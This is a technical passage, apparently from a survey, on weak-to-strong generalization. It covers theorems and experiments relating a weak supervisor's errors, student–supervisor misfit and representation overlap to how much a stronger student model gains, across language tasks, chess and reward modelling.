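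### Fitting noisy labels and still generalizing

A trained supervisor is a fixed function of its input, so its errors are never random like the coin flips above. It gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time, and a student with suitable features could reproduce that answer. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that such errors can still behave like noise if the student gets enough weak labels.

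Both models in their analysis are linear classifiers on pretrained features, which are Gaussian random variables. The supervisor trains on $n$ correct labels and then labels $m = n^u$ new examples, with $u > 1$. Three numbers describe the student's features:

- $p$ sets their total number, $n^p$, which is larger than the number of training examples.
- $r$ sets how many are "favoured", meaning that they vary more than the others and so have more influence on training. There are $n^r$ of these.
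- $q$ helps set how much they stand out. A favoured feature has about $n^{p-q-r}$ times the variance of an ordinary one, so a larger $q + r$ makes the favoured features fainter.

The true label is the sign of one favoured feature. The supervisor has its own values $p_w$, $q_w$ and $r_w$, and its features are a subset of the student's, so the student can represent the supervisor exactly. Each model uses the smallest weights that fit all its training labels.

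As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls to 50% if $p_w + 1 < 2(q_w + r_w)$. Its labels are then almost worthless individually. But the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

$$u > q_w + r_w - \min\{1 - r,\; p + 1 - 2(q + r)\}$$

and falls to 50% if $u$ is below this threshold. A supervisor with fainter features raises the number of weak labels required, and a student with clearer features lowers it. The theorem also has two upper limits, $u < q + r$ and $u < \tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 + q + r - q_w - r_w)$. The first marks the range that Wu and Sahai study, and the second is a technical assumption that they believe is essentially necessary.

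For example, take $p = 3$, $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$ for the student, and $p_w = 1.9$, $q_w = 1.1$ and $r_w = 0.5$ for the supervisor. The condition is then $u > 1.6 - 0.5 = 1.1$, and the lower of the two upper limits on $u$ is 1.3. If the supervisor has 1,000 correct labels, the student would need more than about 2,000 weak labels, and the theorem applies up to about 7,900. Raising $q_w$ to 1.2 doubles the requirement to about 4,000. These figures only illustrate how the condition scales, because the theorem ignores constant factors and describes the limit of very large $n$.

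The proof tracks how much of the true feature survives in the student's weights, and how much the other features contaminate them. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the first to the second, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda)$$

A ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The supervisor's labels are very slightly correlated with the true feature, which adds up over many examples. Most of the supervisor's errors come from a huge number of ordinary features, to which the student gives little weight.

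In simulations with $n = 50$ and between 50 and about 160 weak labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually, without a sharp transition, but the theory correctly predicted which settings would work. A cruder student that averaged the positive examples did significantly better than one that fitted every label. Averaging resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, so this result also favours stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* finds a related result for a small convolutional network with scarce data, where the amount of data the student has determines whether fitting wrong labels is harmful.

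Wu and Sahai also expect a third outcome, which they do not prove. If the supervisor's errors lie mostly along one feature, and the student gives that feature less weight than the favoured features but more than the ordinary ones, the student would learn to imitate the supervisor once it had enough weak labels. More weak labels would then eventually lower the gain, whereas in the proved case they raise it. The effect of dataset size on the gain may therefore depend on how the supervisor's errors are structured.

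*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a supervisor that confuses the thing it should recognise with its usual setting, such as cows with pasture. If atypical examples, such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels, the student always gains from enough weak labels. If the two shares differ, the student may not gain even from unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. That square is 64 times as large for shares of 5% and 45% as for shares of 5% and 10%.

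Even errors that come only from a supervisor's limited size limit the gain. In the random-feature networks studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student's error can be no lower than the square of its supervisor's error, where both are squared errors scaled so that an untrained model has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01, but no lower.

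### Could errors explain the low gain in reward modelling?

A small reward model might judge answers by surface qualities such as length or a confident tone. A large language model almost certainly represents these qualities, so it could easily copy the resulting errors. If so, reward modelling resembles the long-prompt experiment more than the random one.

Some of the evidence fits, including the early loss of accuracy in reward-modelling students much larger than their supervisors. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* added a penalty that kept the student's internal activations close to those of the pretrained model. For students trained on the UltraFeedback preferences, the penalty raised their lead over the supervisor on Anthropic Helpful from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Without it, the students had probably learned something specific to UltraFeedback, but that could just as well be a quirk of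 the dataset's human preferences as an error of the supervisor.

However, if copied errors were the main obstacle in reward modelling, stopping training at the ideal moment should help a lot, and it helped less than on language tasks. This isn't decisive, because students may learn very easy errors almost immediately, leaving no good moment to stop. The mechanism that Liu and colleagues describe also seems unlikely in reward modelling. OpenAI divided one pool of comparisons between supervisor and student, so unusual examples were probably about equally common in both halves.

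Llama students recovered about 84% of the total gap on public preference data, which is also evidence against the idea that preference errors are always easy to copy. The errors could still be easy for OpenAI's models to copy, since that depends on the student.

Repeating the label-flipping experiment on reward modelling and chess would help to show how much the structure of the supervisor's errors matters. If reward-modelling students gained much more from randomly flipped labels than from real weak labels of equal accuracy, error structure would be a large part of the explanation. If PGR stayed near 10% with random flips, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps low salience. The experiment would need plenty of data, because labels randomly flipped to 62% accuracy require roughly 17 times as many examples as correct labels.

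The second is to train a linear probe on the pretrained student's activations to predict which examples the supervisor gets wrong. An AUROC near 50% would mean that the probe predicts the errors no better than chance, and a high AUROC would mean that the student could easily learn them. If error structure explains why PGR differs between tasks, PGR should be low where the AUROC is high.

In reward modelling, when the human label is close to a coin toss, no probe can predict whether the supervisor will match it, so this test would make the supervisor's errors look more random than they are. Counting only the errors that the strong ceiling corrects would remove most of this effect.

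Nobody appears to have made either measurement across language tasks, chess and reward modelling. Burns and colleagues used artificial labels only on language datasets, and they list the effect of different label errors as an open question. They report agreement figures for all three kinds of task, but for students that had already finished training. *Great Models Think Alike* compares the mistakes of supervisors and untrained students, but only on 15 language tasks.

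### Forecasting the gain from errors

Even with such a measurement, error structure would be hard to use for forecasting, because finding a supervisor's errors requires correct labels. Li and Cai prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can replace those labels. They construct two situations that have the same inputs, supervisor predictions and student, and differ only in the true answers. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other, and no one can tell which situation applies without information about the true answers.

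The proof allows the true answers to be almost anything, and real tasks may be less contrived. Li and Cai also show that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to determine whether the student gains. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

They also simulated a collection of supervisors to see how well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its usefulness to a student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. All their experiments are synthetic, so they don't show whether the same drop occurs with real supervisors.

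## How far the student departs from its supervisor

*Misfit* is the difference that remains after training between a student's predictions and the weak labels it learned from. Measuring it doesn't require correct labels, unlike finding the supervisor's errors. On tasks with numerical answers, misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. On questions with two possible answers, the simplest version is the share of questions on which their answers differ.

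Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. Most of these conditions fail in the original experiments. If the result held for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, misfit would give a minimum for the gain without any correct labels.

### The theorem for numerical answers

Write $t$ for the true answers, $w$ for the supervisor's predictions and $s$ for the student's, and let $\|a-b\|^2$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The theorem is

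$$\|s-t\|^2 \;\le\; \|w-t\|^2 - \|s-w\|^2$$

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof needs four premises:

- The student's representation is fixed. Only an output head, a simple function on top of the frozen features, learns from the weak labels.
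- The possible heads form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also a possible head. Linear heads satisfy this.
- The student can express the true answer, so some possible head is correct everywhere.
- The student fits the weak labels as well as any possible head could, over the whole distribution of inputs.

By the last premise, the student is the *projection* of the supervisor onto the set of functions the student can express, meaning the function in that set closest to the supervisor. The proof has four steps, where $\langle a, b\rangle$ is the average of $a(x)\,b(x)$ over inputs.

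1. Start at the student and move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the truth, to $s + \lambda(t-s)$. The student can express both $s$ and $t$, and the set is convex, so the student can express this point too.
2. No point in the set is closer to the supervisor than $s$, so $\|s + \lambda(t-s) - w\|^2 \ge \|s-w\|^2$.
3. Expanding the left side and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $2\langle t-s,\, s-w\rangle + \lambda\|t-s\|^2 \ge 0$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, so $\langle t-s,\, s-w\rangle \ge 0$.
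4. The supervisor's error expands to $\|t-w\|^2 = \|t-s\|^2 + \|s-w\|^2 + 2\langle t-s,\, s-w\rangle$. The last term is not negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

With linear heads, the gain equals the misfit exactly, because the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving the set. The same argument then shows that the inner product in step 3 cannot be positive either, so it is zero.

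Training on weak labels tries to reduce misfit, and the theorem links gains only to the misfit that remains once no possible head fits those labels better. An untrained student also has a large misfit, but this doesn't make it better than its supervisor.

Convexity matters because a gap in the set of predictions the student can make can leave it with a larger error than the supervisor. Suppose there is one number to predict, the true answer is 0 and the supervisor predicts 2. If the student can only predict 0 or 3, it picks 3, which is closer to 2. Its squared error is 9, compared with the supervisor's 4, even though it could have predicted 0.

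### When the student cannot express the truth

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the inequality for a student whose best head has a small squared error $\varepsilon$ and which trains on $n$ weakly labelled examples. This version adds error terms, one proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and others inversely proportional to the fourth root of $n$. These terms can be large, since an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 contributes a term proportional to 0.1, and halving the terms that depend on $n$ takes 16 times as much data.

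Li and Cai replace the inequality with an exact formula for a student that projects onto a linear set. Let $r = w - s$ be the part of the weak labels that the student leaves out, so that the misfit is $\|r\|^2$. Then

$$\text{gain} = \|r\|^2 - 2\langle t, r\rangle$$

If the student can express the truth, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, the last term depends on whether the part of the supervisor's answers that the student left out was right or wrong. Their two example situations look identical without true answers, and the misfit is 1 in both. In one, the student did worse than its supervisor because the supervisor was right about something the student could not express. In the other, the student did better because the supervisor had the same thing backwards.

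A supervisor trained on correct labels will usually have learned some of what the student cannot express. The last term would then be positive, and misfit would overstate the gain. I infer this from the formula. Li and Cai do not prove it, but the data below fit it.

### How well it worked for regression

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data, where a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one on 100 tasks. The gain was "more or less exactly" the misfit, even when the student could not quite represent the true function. This also held when they added a nonlinear function after the linear head, which makes the set of heads non-convex. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient but evidently not always necessary.

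They then swapped the two networks, so that the larger one supervised the smaller one. Misfit now matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The same thing happened without swapping when they gave both networks much less pretraining data (5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 each). With so little data, the smaller network learned the better representation. In all these cases, misfit matched the size of the change in performance, but whether the student did better or worse than its supervisor depended on which network had the better representation.

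The team also predicted properties of molecules, using a pretrained model called MolBERT as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. To choose among the eight resulting students, they tried picking the one with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. The table compares this difference with the student's true error, using their reported averages over three splits of each dataset.

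| Dataset | Rank correlation between predicted and true student error | Amount by which misfit exceeded the gain | Range of true student errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop (solubility in fat) | 0.93 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 1.07 to 1.24 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 0.64 | 1.1 to 3.4 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| FreeSolv (energy released on dissolving) | 0.57 | 0.1 to 6.5 | 3.8 to 10.4 |

The rule picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL but not on FreeSolv. Under the simple theorem, misfit should be no larger than the gain, but it was larger for all 24 students. On ESOL, the predicted error was negative for four of the eight students, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the extra error terms are not negligible.

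A more basic problem is that the rule requires the supervisor's error, which can't be measured without correct labels. The rule also compares students of different supervisors on a single dataset, so ranking them well doesn't show that misfit would rank different tasks correctly.

### Extending the theorem to classification

The language tasks are classification problems, in which models output probabilities and train with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They use Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two predictions are. Each one comes from a convex function $\psi$:

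$$D_\psi(x, y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \psi'(y)\,(x-y)$$

Choosing $\psi(x) = x^2$ gives the squared difference $(x-y)^2$. Another choice gives the KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. The key inequality in the proof above has a version for every Bregman divergence, so the rest of the argument still holds.

KL divergence complicates the proof because it is not symmetric. The proof works only if the student minimises the divergence with its own prediction first, whereas ordinary cross-entropy training puts the weak label first. The set of heads is also not convex, which is a second complication. A typical classification head applies a sigmoid to a linear function, and the average of two such heads is usually not a head of the same form.

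Mulgund and Pabbaraju deal with the second problem by training $k$ heads at once and using a weighted average of their probabilities. They prove that, if the student can express the truth,

$$\text{student's cross-entropy} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's cross-entropy} - \text{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor}) + O(1/\sqrt{k})$$

The KL term is the misfit. The last term halves when $k$ quadruples and grows with the square root of the number of classes. The inequality allows a gain of zero, because a student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly will do so, which makes the misfit zero.

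### Tests on four language datasets

They tested this on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, where the task is to classify product reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2, the smallest model of its family, supervised GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. They trained only the output heads of the supervisor and students, with 100 heads per student, and averaged the results over 10 random initialisations.

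On all four datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. As the student grew from Medium to XL, misfit rose and the loss fell. Accuracy also never fell as the student grew on SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, but it did on BoolQ. The same pattern appeared on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where AlexNet supervised the two DINO models.

Misfit matched the reduction in loss less well in amount than in direction. It was larger on every language dataset and both image datasets. Increasing $k$ from 1 to 100 narrowed the gap on everything except ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes probably made the error term too large for the effect to show. Mulgund and Pabbaraju mainly attribute the gap to a failure of the assumption that the student can express the truth, since the students still had a substantial test loss after training on correct labels.

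To check this, they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels (the ceiling), which the student can express by construction. When they plotted the results for the language and image datasets together, gain tracked misfit much more closely. This is probably the best evidence that misfit can be compared between tasks. But the check measures how much closer the student is to the ceiling than its supervisor was, and a student can get closer to an imperfect ceiling by making the same mistakes. It also requires correct labels to train the ceiling.

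The results within each dataset are weaker evidence than they look. Each dataset has three students and one supervisor, and misfit increases with the students' size, so anything else that improves with size would correlate with the gain just as well. Comparing SciQ with BoolQ would be more interesting, because fine-tuned students of equally accurate supervisors had very different gains on the two, but these experiments trained only heads, and with an unusual objective.

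### Students with all their parameters fine-tuned

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole student in their experiments on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. A large network that can adjust all its parameters can probably express its much smaller supervisor's predictions almost exactly. The projection would then be the supervisor itself, with a misfit near zero and no gain. The misfit in real students must come mostly from limited data and training, which the projection argument doesn't cover.

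Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version without a fixed representation, a convex set or a student able to express the truth. They average over the randomness of training both models. For squared error, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s-t\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|w-t\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|s-w\|^2 + \epsilon$$

Without the premises, a gain is guaranteed only if the misfit is larger than a residual $\epsilon$. If the whole experiment were repeated many times with differently trained supervisors, we could average the supervisors from the runs that ended with the same student. The residual is twice the student's typical error multiplied by its typical distance from this average supervisor. For example, if the error is 0.3 and the distance is 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 0.06. The student's typical error is unknown without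 correct labels, so nobody can calculate $\epsilon$ in the situation the experiments are meant to imitate.

Xu and colleagues fully work out the case of a regression model with random features. As the student grows, $\epsilon$ goes to zero and the misfit falls towards a positive constant. A larger student is therefore more certain to gain, but gains less. In the GPT-2 experiments, however, misfit rose with student size, so size alone doesn't determine whether misfit rises or falls.

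They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models in full. Students trained on the combined predictions of several supervisors had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor, as the theory predicts. However, combined predictions are usually more accurate than individual ones, so most theories would predict this result.

### Disagreement and accuracy on two-way questions

These theorems are about loss, whereas PGR on language tasks and reward modelling is calculated from accuracy. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.9, the misfit is positive and the student's loss is lower, but both models get the question right.

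For accuracy, there is a simple exact formula. Let $D$ be the share of questions on which student and supervisor disagree, and let $q$ be the share of those disagreements in which the supervisor is wrong. With two possible answers, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. The student therefore corrects a fraction $Dq$ of all questions and spoils a fraction $D(1-q)$, so

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = Dq - D(1-q) = D(2q-1)$$

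If the student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of the questions ($D = 0.2$) and is right in 80% of those cases ($q = 0.8$), it corrects 16% of the supervisor's answers and introduces errors in 4%, a gain of 12 points. With the same $D$ and $q = 0.5$, it corrects 10% and introduces errors in 10%, so the gain is zero. When $q$ is below 0.5, disagreement lowers accuracy.

We can measure $D$ without correct labels, but we need them to measure $q$. Ranking tasks by misfit is therefore a reliable way to rank them by gain only if $q$ is similar across tasks. Suppose a student disagrees with its supervisor on 10% of questions about film reviews, with $q = 0.9$, and on 30% of questions comparing chatbot answers, with $q = 0.6$. The gains are 8 points on film reviews and 6 points on chatbot answers, even though misfit is three times as large on chatbot answers.

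We should expect $q$ to vary between tasks, because it is high when most of the labels the student rejects are wrong, and that depends on how salient the task is and how easily the student can copy the supervisor's errors. Doubtful test labels also lower the measured $q$ but leave $D$ unchanged. Reward modelling has such labels, so misfit would overstate its measured gain compared with cleaner tasks, even if the students were equally good at correcting their supervisors.

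The regression theorem doesn't apply to models whose predictions are all exactly 0 or 1. The average of two such models is not always another one, so the set isn't convex. If the theorem did apply, it would require $D(2q-1) \ge D$, since the average squared difference between two such models is $D$. That would mean $q = 1$, with the supervisor wrong in every disagreement. Charikar and colleagues similarly say that, under their premises, misfit in regression is only ever in the correct direction, while in classification the kind of disagreement may matter.

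They still expect more misfit to help in classification, and cite the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added for language tasks. The term reduced agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

This worked because $q$ was high, but it doesn't always work. On BoolQ with a GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence term lowered Qwen-14B's PGR from 4% to −11%. However $D$ changed, the change of sign means that $q$ fell from just above one half to below it, so the student introduced more errors than it corrected.

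### Chess, where disagreement rose without a gain

Chess is a clear counterexample to the idea that more misfit means more gain. With the smallest supervisors, OpenAI's larger students were about as accurate as its smaller ones, and PGR was close to zero, even though the larger students agreed with their supervisors less.

On two-way questions, this could happen only if $q$ fell towards one half. Chess allows another possibility, because a position usually has dozens of legal moves and only one counts as correct. When student and supervisor choose different moves, both can be wrong. If the student is right in a share $q$ of the disagreements and the supervisor in a share $p$, then

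$$\text{gain in accuracy} = D(q-p)$$

The remaining share of disagreements, $1-q-p$, adds to misfit but doesn't change accuracy. The table gives an invented example with 100 puzzles, of which the supervisor solves 10.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Same move as the supervisor | 60 | 40 |
| Different move | 40 | 60 |
| of which the supervisor is right | 3 | 4 |
| of which the student is right | 5 | 6 |
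| of which both are wrong | 32 | 50 |
| Puzzles the student solves | 12 | 12 |

The larger student disagrees with its supervisor 50% more often than the smaller one does, but both gain 2 points. In almost all the extra disagreements, the larger student replaces one wrong move with another. This is easy when the supervisor is wrong on most puzzles, because a puzzle has many wrong moves and the student can reject the supervisor's move without finding the right one.

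The proof assumes that the student can express the true answer, and this is the assumption that most plainly fails. It lets the student always move towards the truth, so whatever the student discards from the weak labels must be error. On many puzzles a language model can't do this. The open models that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on correct labels solved between 15% and 55% of their test puzzles. More training data would raise these scores, so they don't prove that the models couldn't express the answers, but they suggest that a student that rejects a bad move is often left with another bad move.

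Other premises fail too, because Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, trained on single moves instead of probabilities, and scored exact matches instead of loss. Full fine-tuning can't explain why chess differs, though, because they also used it on language tasks, where larger students disagreed more and PGR rose. Measuring how much of the chess result comes from pairs of wrong moves would require counting them for each size of student. Burns and colleagues report overall agreement on chess, which doesn't separate the two kinds of disagreement.

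### What misfit can tell us without correct labels

Even where misfit tracks the gain well, it can be measured only after the student has finished training, when the student itself can be tested. It therefore can't be used to predict whether chess or film reviews will yield the larger gain.

Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, a student's gain in accuracy can never be larger than $D$, on two-way questions or in chess. Measuring $D$ requires no correct labels. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 3% of questions has gained at most 3 points. A student that disagrees on 30% may have gained or lost up to 30 points, and only correct labels for some of those disagreements can narrow that range.

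## Overlap between the two models' internal representations

Anyone with unlabelled examples can compare the two models' internal representations before the student trains, whereas misfit can be measured only afterwards. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) uses this comparison to work out which of the supervisor's mistakes a student will copy. As in Li and Cai's formula, a student copies only the mistakes that its own features can express. The paper adds that the supervisor's mistakes come from what the supervisor's features cannot express.

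### What a model's features can express

A pretrained model turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation. Like Charikar and colleagues, Xue and colleagues assume that fine-tuning only learns a function of these numbers, called a head. Xue and colleagues use a weighted sum as the head, so two inputs with the same representation get the same output, whatever the weights.

Suppose three film reviews deserve ratings of 5, 1 and 2, but the supervisor misses the sarcasm in the second and represents the first two identically. Any head on its representations must rate those two the same, and the one with the lowest squared error predicts 3, 3 and 2. Let $y$ be the correct ratings and let $P_w$ turn any list of ratings into the closest list the supervisor can produce, so $P_w y = (3, 3, 2)$. The supervisor cannot express the remainder, $(I - P_w)y = (2, -2, 0)$, where $I$ leaves a list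 unchanged.

A student now trains on the ratings 3, 3 and 2. If its features separate all three reviews, it can fit any three ratings, so it copies the weak labels exactly. The ceiling would have learned 5, 1 and 2. The ceiling's ratings minus the student's equal $P_s(I - P_w)y$, the part of the labels that the student can represent and the supervisor cannot. If the student's features also fail to separate the first two reviews, this difference is zero, but only because the ceiling cannot separate them either.

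For real models, $P_w$ and $P_s$ come from *kernels*. A kernel $K$ is an $n \times n$ table for $n$ examples. Each entry is the inner product of two examples' representations, which is large when the model represents them as similar. Then

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + cI\right)^{-1}$$

Here $c$ stands for regularization, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions. Because of it, a model can express a pattern only partly. A pattern across the examples with strength $\lambda$ in the kernel keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$ of its size. With $c = 0.1$, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 91% and one of strength 0.01 keeps 9%.

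The kernels include only the *principal representations*, the directions along which a model's representations vary enough to be estimated accurately from a moderate sample. The representations often also vary slightly along a huge number of other directions, which together identify each individual example. A student can use these directions to memorise its training labels, but the patterns it memorises don't recur in new examples, so they hardly affect its test score.

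### The theorem

Call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's the *shortfall*. Xue and colleagues prove that, for numerical answers and enough data,

$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\|P_s(I - P_w)\,y\|^2$$

With little regularization, the student's error is about the shortfall plus the ceiling's error. Substituting this into the definition of PGR, with squared error as the score, gives

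$$\text{PGR} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{shortfall}}{\text{supervisor's error} - \text{ceiling's error}}$$

So the theorem covers the quantity we want to explain, but every term on the right requires correct labels.

Their simplest case shows where a gain comes from. The correct answer $y$ is a random number with variance 1, and the student has a feature equal to $y$. The supervisor has only a noisy version, $q = \sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1.

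1. The best prediction of $y$ from $q$ is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, which is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$.
2. The supervisor is therefore off by $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$. Its average squared error is $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4$.
3. The student has no principal feature for $\zeta$, so it keeps only $0.6y$. It is off by $0.4y$, an average squared error of 0.16.

The ceiling's error is close to zero, so PGR is 60%. If we replace 0.6 with a general share $\eta$, the supervisor's error is $1 - \eta$, the student's is $(1-\eta)^2$ and PGR is $\eta$. The gain is $\eta(1-\eta)$, which is largest at $\eta = 0.5$. As the supervisor improves beyond that point, PGR keeps rising while the gain shrinks.

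In this example the student also fits its training labels almost perfectly, because it uses its faint features to memorise the $\zeta$ part of each label. Its misfit is near zero on the training examples. On new examples it is 0.24, which equals the gain, as the theorem of Charikar and colleagues would suggest. Measuring misfit only on the training data would wrongly suggest that the student had copied its supervisor.

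### Ranking supervisors without labels

Xue and colleagues get a measure that needs no labels by dropping $y$ and keeping the *operator norm* $\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\text{op}}$, the largest factor by which $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any list of labels. The shortfall is at most the square of this norm times the average squared label. A lower norm should therefore go with a lower student error, which they tested in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors.

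| | Molecules | Embedding models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Supervisors | 150 small transformers | 22 models | 28 models |
| Datasets | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Two sets of moral judgements, Justice and Commonsense | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA |
| What the student trains | Linear head | Linear head | Whole model |
| Representations in the kernel | Last layer | Last layer | Activations across layers |
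| Choice of tuning constants | One setting for all three datasets | One setting for both datasets | Best setting for each dataset |

The norm correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. The strength of this evidence depends on how four constants were tuned in each experiment. The student has a threshold that decides which directions count as principal and a regularization constant $c$, and the supervisors share another such pair.

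For the molecules, all four constants were 0.1. For the embedding models, the supervisors' constants were much smaller than the student's, and some other settings gave weaker correlations. For the language models, the team tried two thresholds and, for each side, seven values of $c$, or 98 combinations in all, and reported the best one for each dataset. Picking the best requires the students' true errors, so those correlations are optimistic and the procedure wasn't really label-free. But even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. With 28 supervisors, a correlation beyond 0.37 in either direction would arise at random about one time in 20, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

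Among the smaller language models, the norm still predicted how well the student would do, while two simpler measures, the size of the representation and the number of principal dimensions, did not predict it well. Size was also unreliable in the molecular experiment, where some transformers with 64-dimensional representations were better supervisors than others with 128, probably because they had pretrained for longer. The supervisor's own accuracy is an equally natural predictor, and it is usually known because the supervisor trains on correct labels. The norm would be more useful if it predicted better than that accuracy.

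The norm can be computed from pretrained models and unlabelled inputs alone, before either model has trained on the task. Its main weakness is that it ranks supervisors by the student's error, not by the gain. On SciQ, Qwen-14B scored higher with Qwen-1.8B as its supervisor than with GPT-2, so a good measure of student error would rank Qwen-1.8B first, even though the gain in points was about three times as large with GPT-2.

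### Two tasks with the same pair of models

Each of these experiments fixes the dataset and the student and varies the supervisor. To explain why gains differ between tasks, we need to fix the pair of models and vary the task. This mainly changes $y$, which the norm does not include.

Suppose two tasks use the same film reviews, one rating how positive each review is and the other how ironic it is. Suppose also that the student has a clean feature for each task and that these two features are unrelated. The supervisor's features are blurred as in the worked case, with $\eta = 0.9$ for positivity and $\eta = 0.5$ for irony.

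| | Tone | Irony |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Student's error | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Gain (reduction in error) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| PGR | 90% | 50% |

The norm is the same for both tasks because it describes the worst possible labelling of these reviews, which here is irony. It guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.5 for either task, so it can't be used to tell the tasks apart.

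The norm could conceivably rank chess against film reviews, because the kernels depend on the inputs and tasks with different inputs therefore get different norms. But it would still describe the worst labelling of each set of inputs. A ranking would also need the same constants for every task, and the language-model experiment chose them separately for each dataset. Xue and colleagues did not test whether the norm ranks datasets.

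Li and Cai examine whether knowing how the supervisor was trained can replace the missing labels. If a supervisor is an exact least-squares fit on known features, its predictions reveal the part of the truth that those features can express. They prove that unlabelled data then determine the gain only if the student's predictions stay within what those features can express. Such a student cannot improve on the supervisor, whose predictions are already the best available within that space. So for this kind of supervisor, we cannot calculate a positive gain without labels.

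### Noise from a small number of labels

Dong and colleagues study a different source of error. Their supervisor has good enough features for the task but makes some random errors because it trains on a limited number of noisy labels. In their example, the task is to recognise a car's brand. A weak model might rely on the many details of the car's shape and a strong model on the logo. If a few noisy labels mislead the weak model about shapes, its mistakes will be almost unrelated to logos. For the strong model, they act as random noise, which averages out over many cars.

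They compare the spaces that contain the two models' relevant features, using five numbers:

- $n$, the number of noisy correct labels on which the supervisor trains
- $N$, the number of weak labels on which the student trains
- $d_w$, the dimension of the supervisor's feature space
- $d_s$, the dimension of the student's feature space
- $d_{s\wedge w}$, the *correlation dimension*, which measures how much the two spaces share

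The correlation dimension is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces. It is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and equals the smaller dimension if one contains the other. The student's error from label noise is proportional to

$$\frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_{s\wedge w}}{n}$$

The supervisor's noise is proportional to $d_w/n$. Both exact formulas assume Gaussian features and have $n - d_w - 1$ in place of $n$. The student inherits all of this noise in the dimensions the two models share, however many weak labels it gets, but only a fraction $d_s/N$ of it in the other dimensions.

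With $d_s = 100$, $d_w = 200$, 10 shared dimensions and $N = 2{,}000$, the student's noise is proportional to $10 + 0.05 \times 190 = 19.5$, compared with 200 for its supervisor. The table gives the same calculation for the three correlation dimensions used in the simulations.

| Correlation dimension | Student's noise as a share of its supervisor's, $N = 2{,}000$ | Same, unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|
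| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 29% | 25% |
| 90 | 48% | 45% |

When noise dominates the errors, PGR is at least 100% minus these shares. The simulations matched the formulas, and PGR was higher when the models shared less. With 90 shared dimensions, the student still beat its supervisor but not a copy of the strong model trained directly on the $n$ correct labels. When the team reduced the label noise to about the size of the errors from imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

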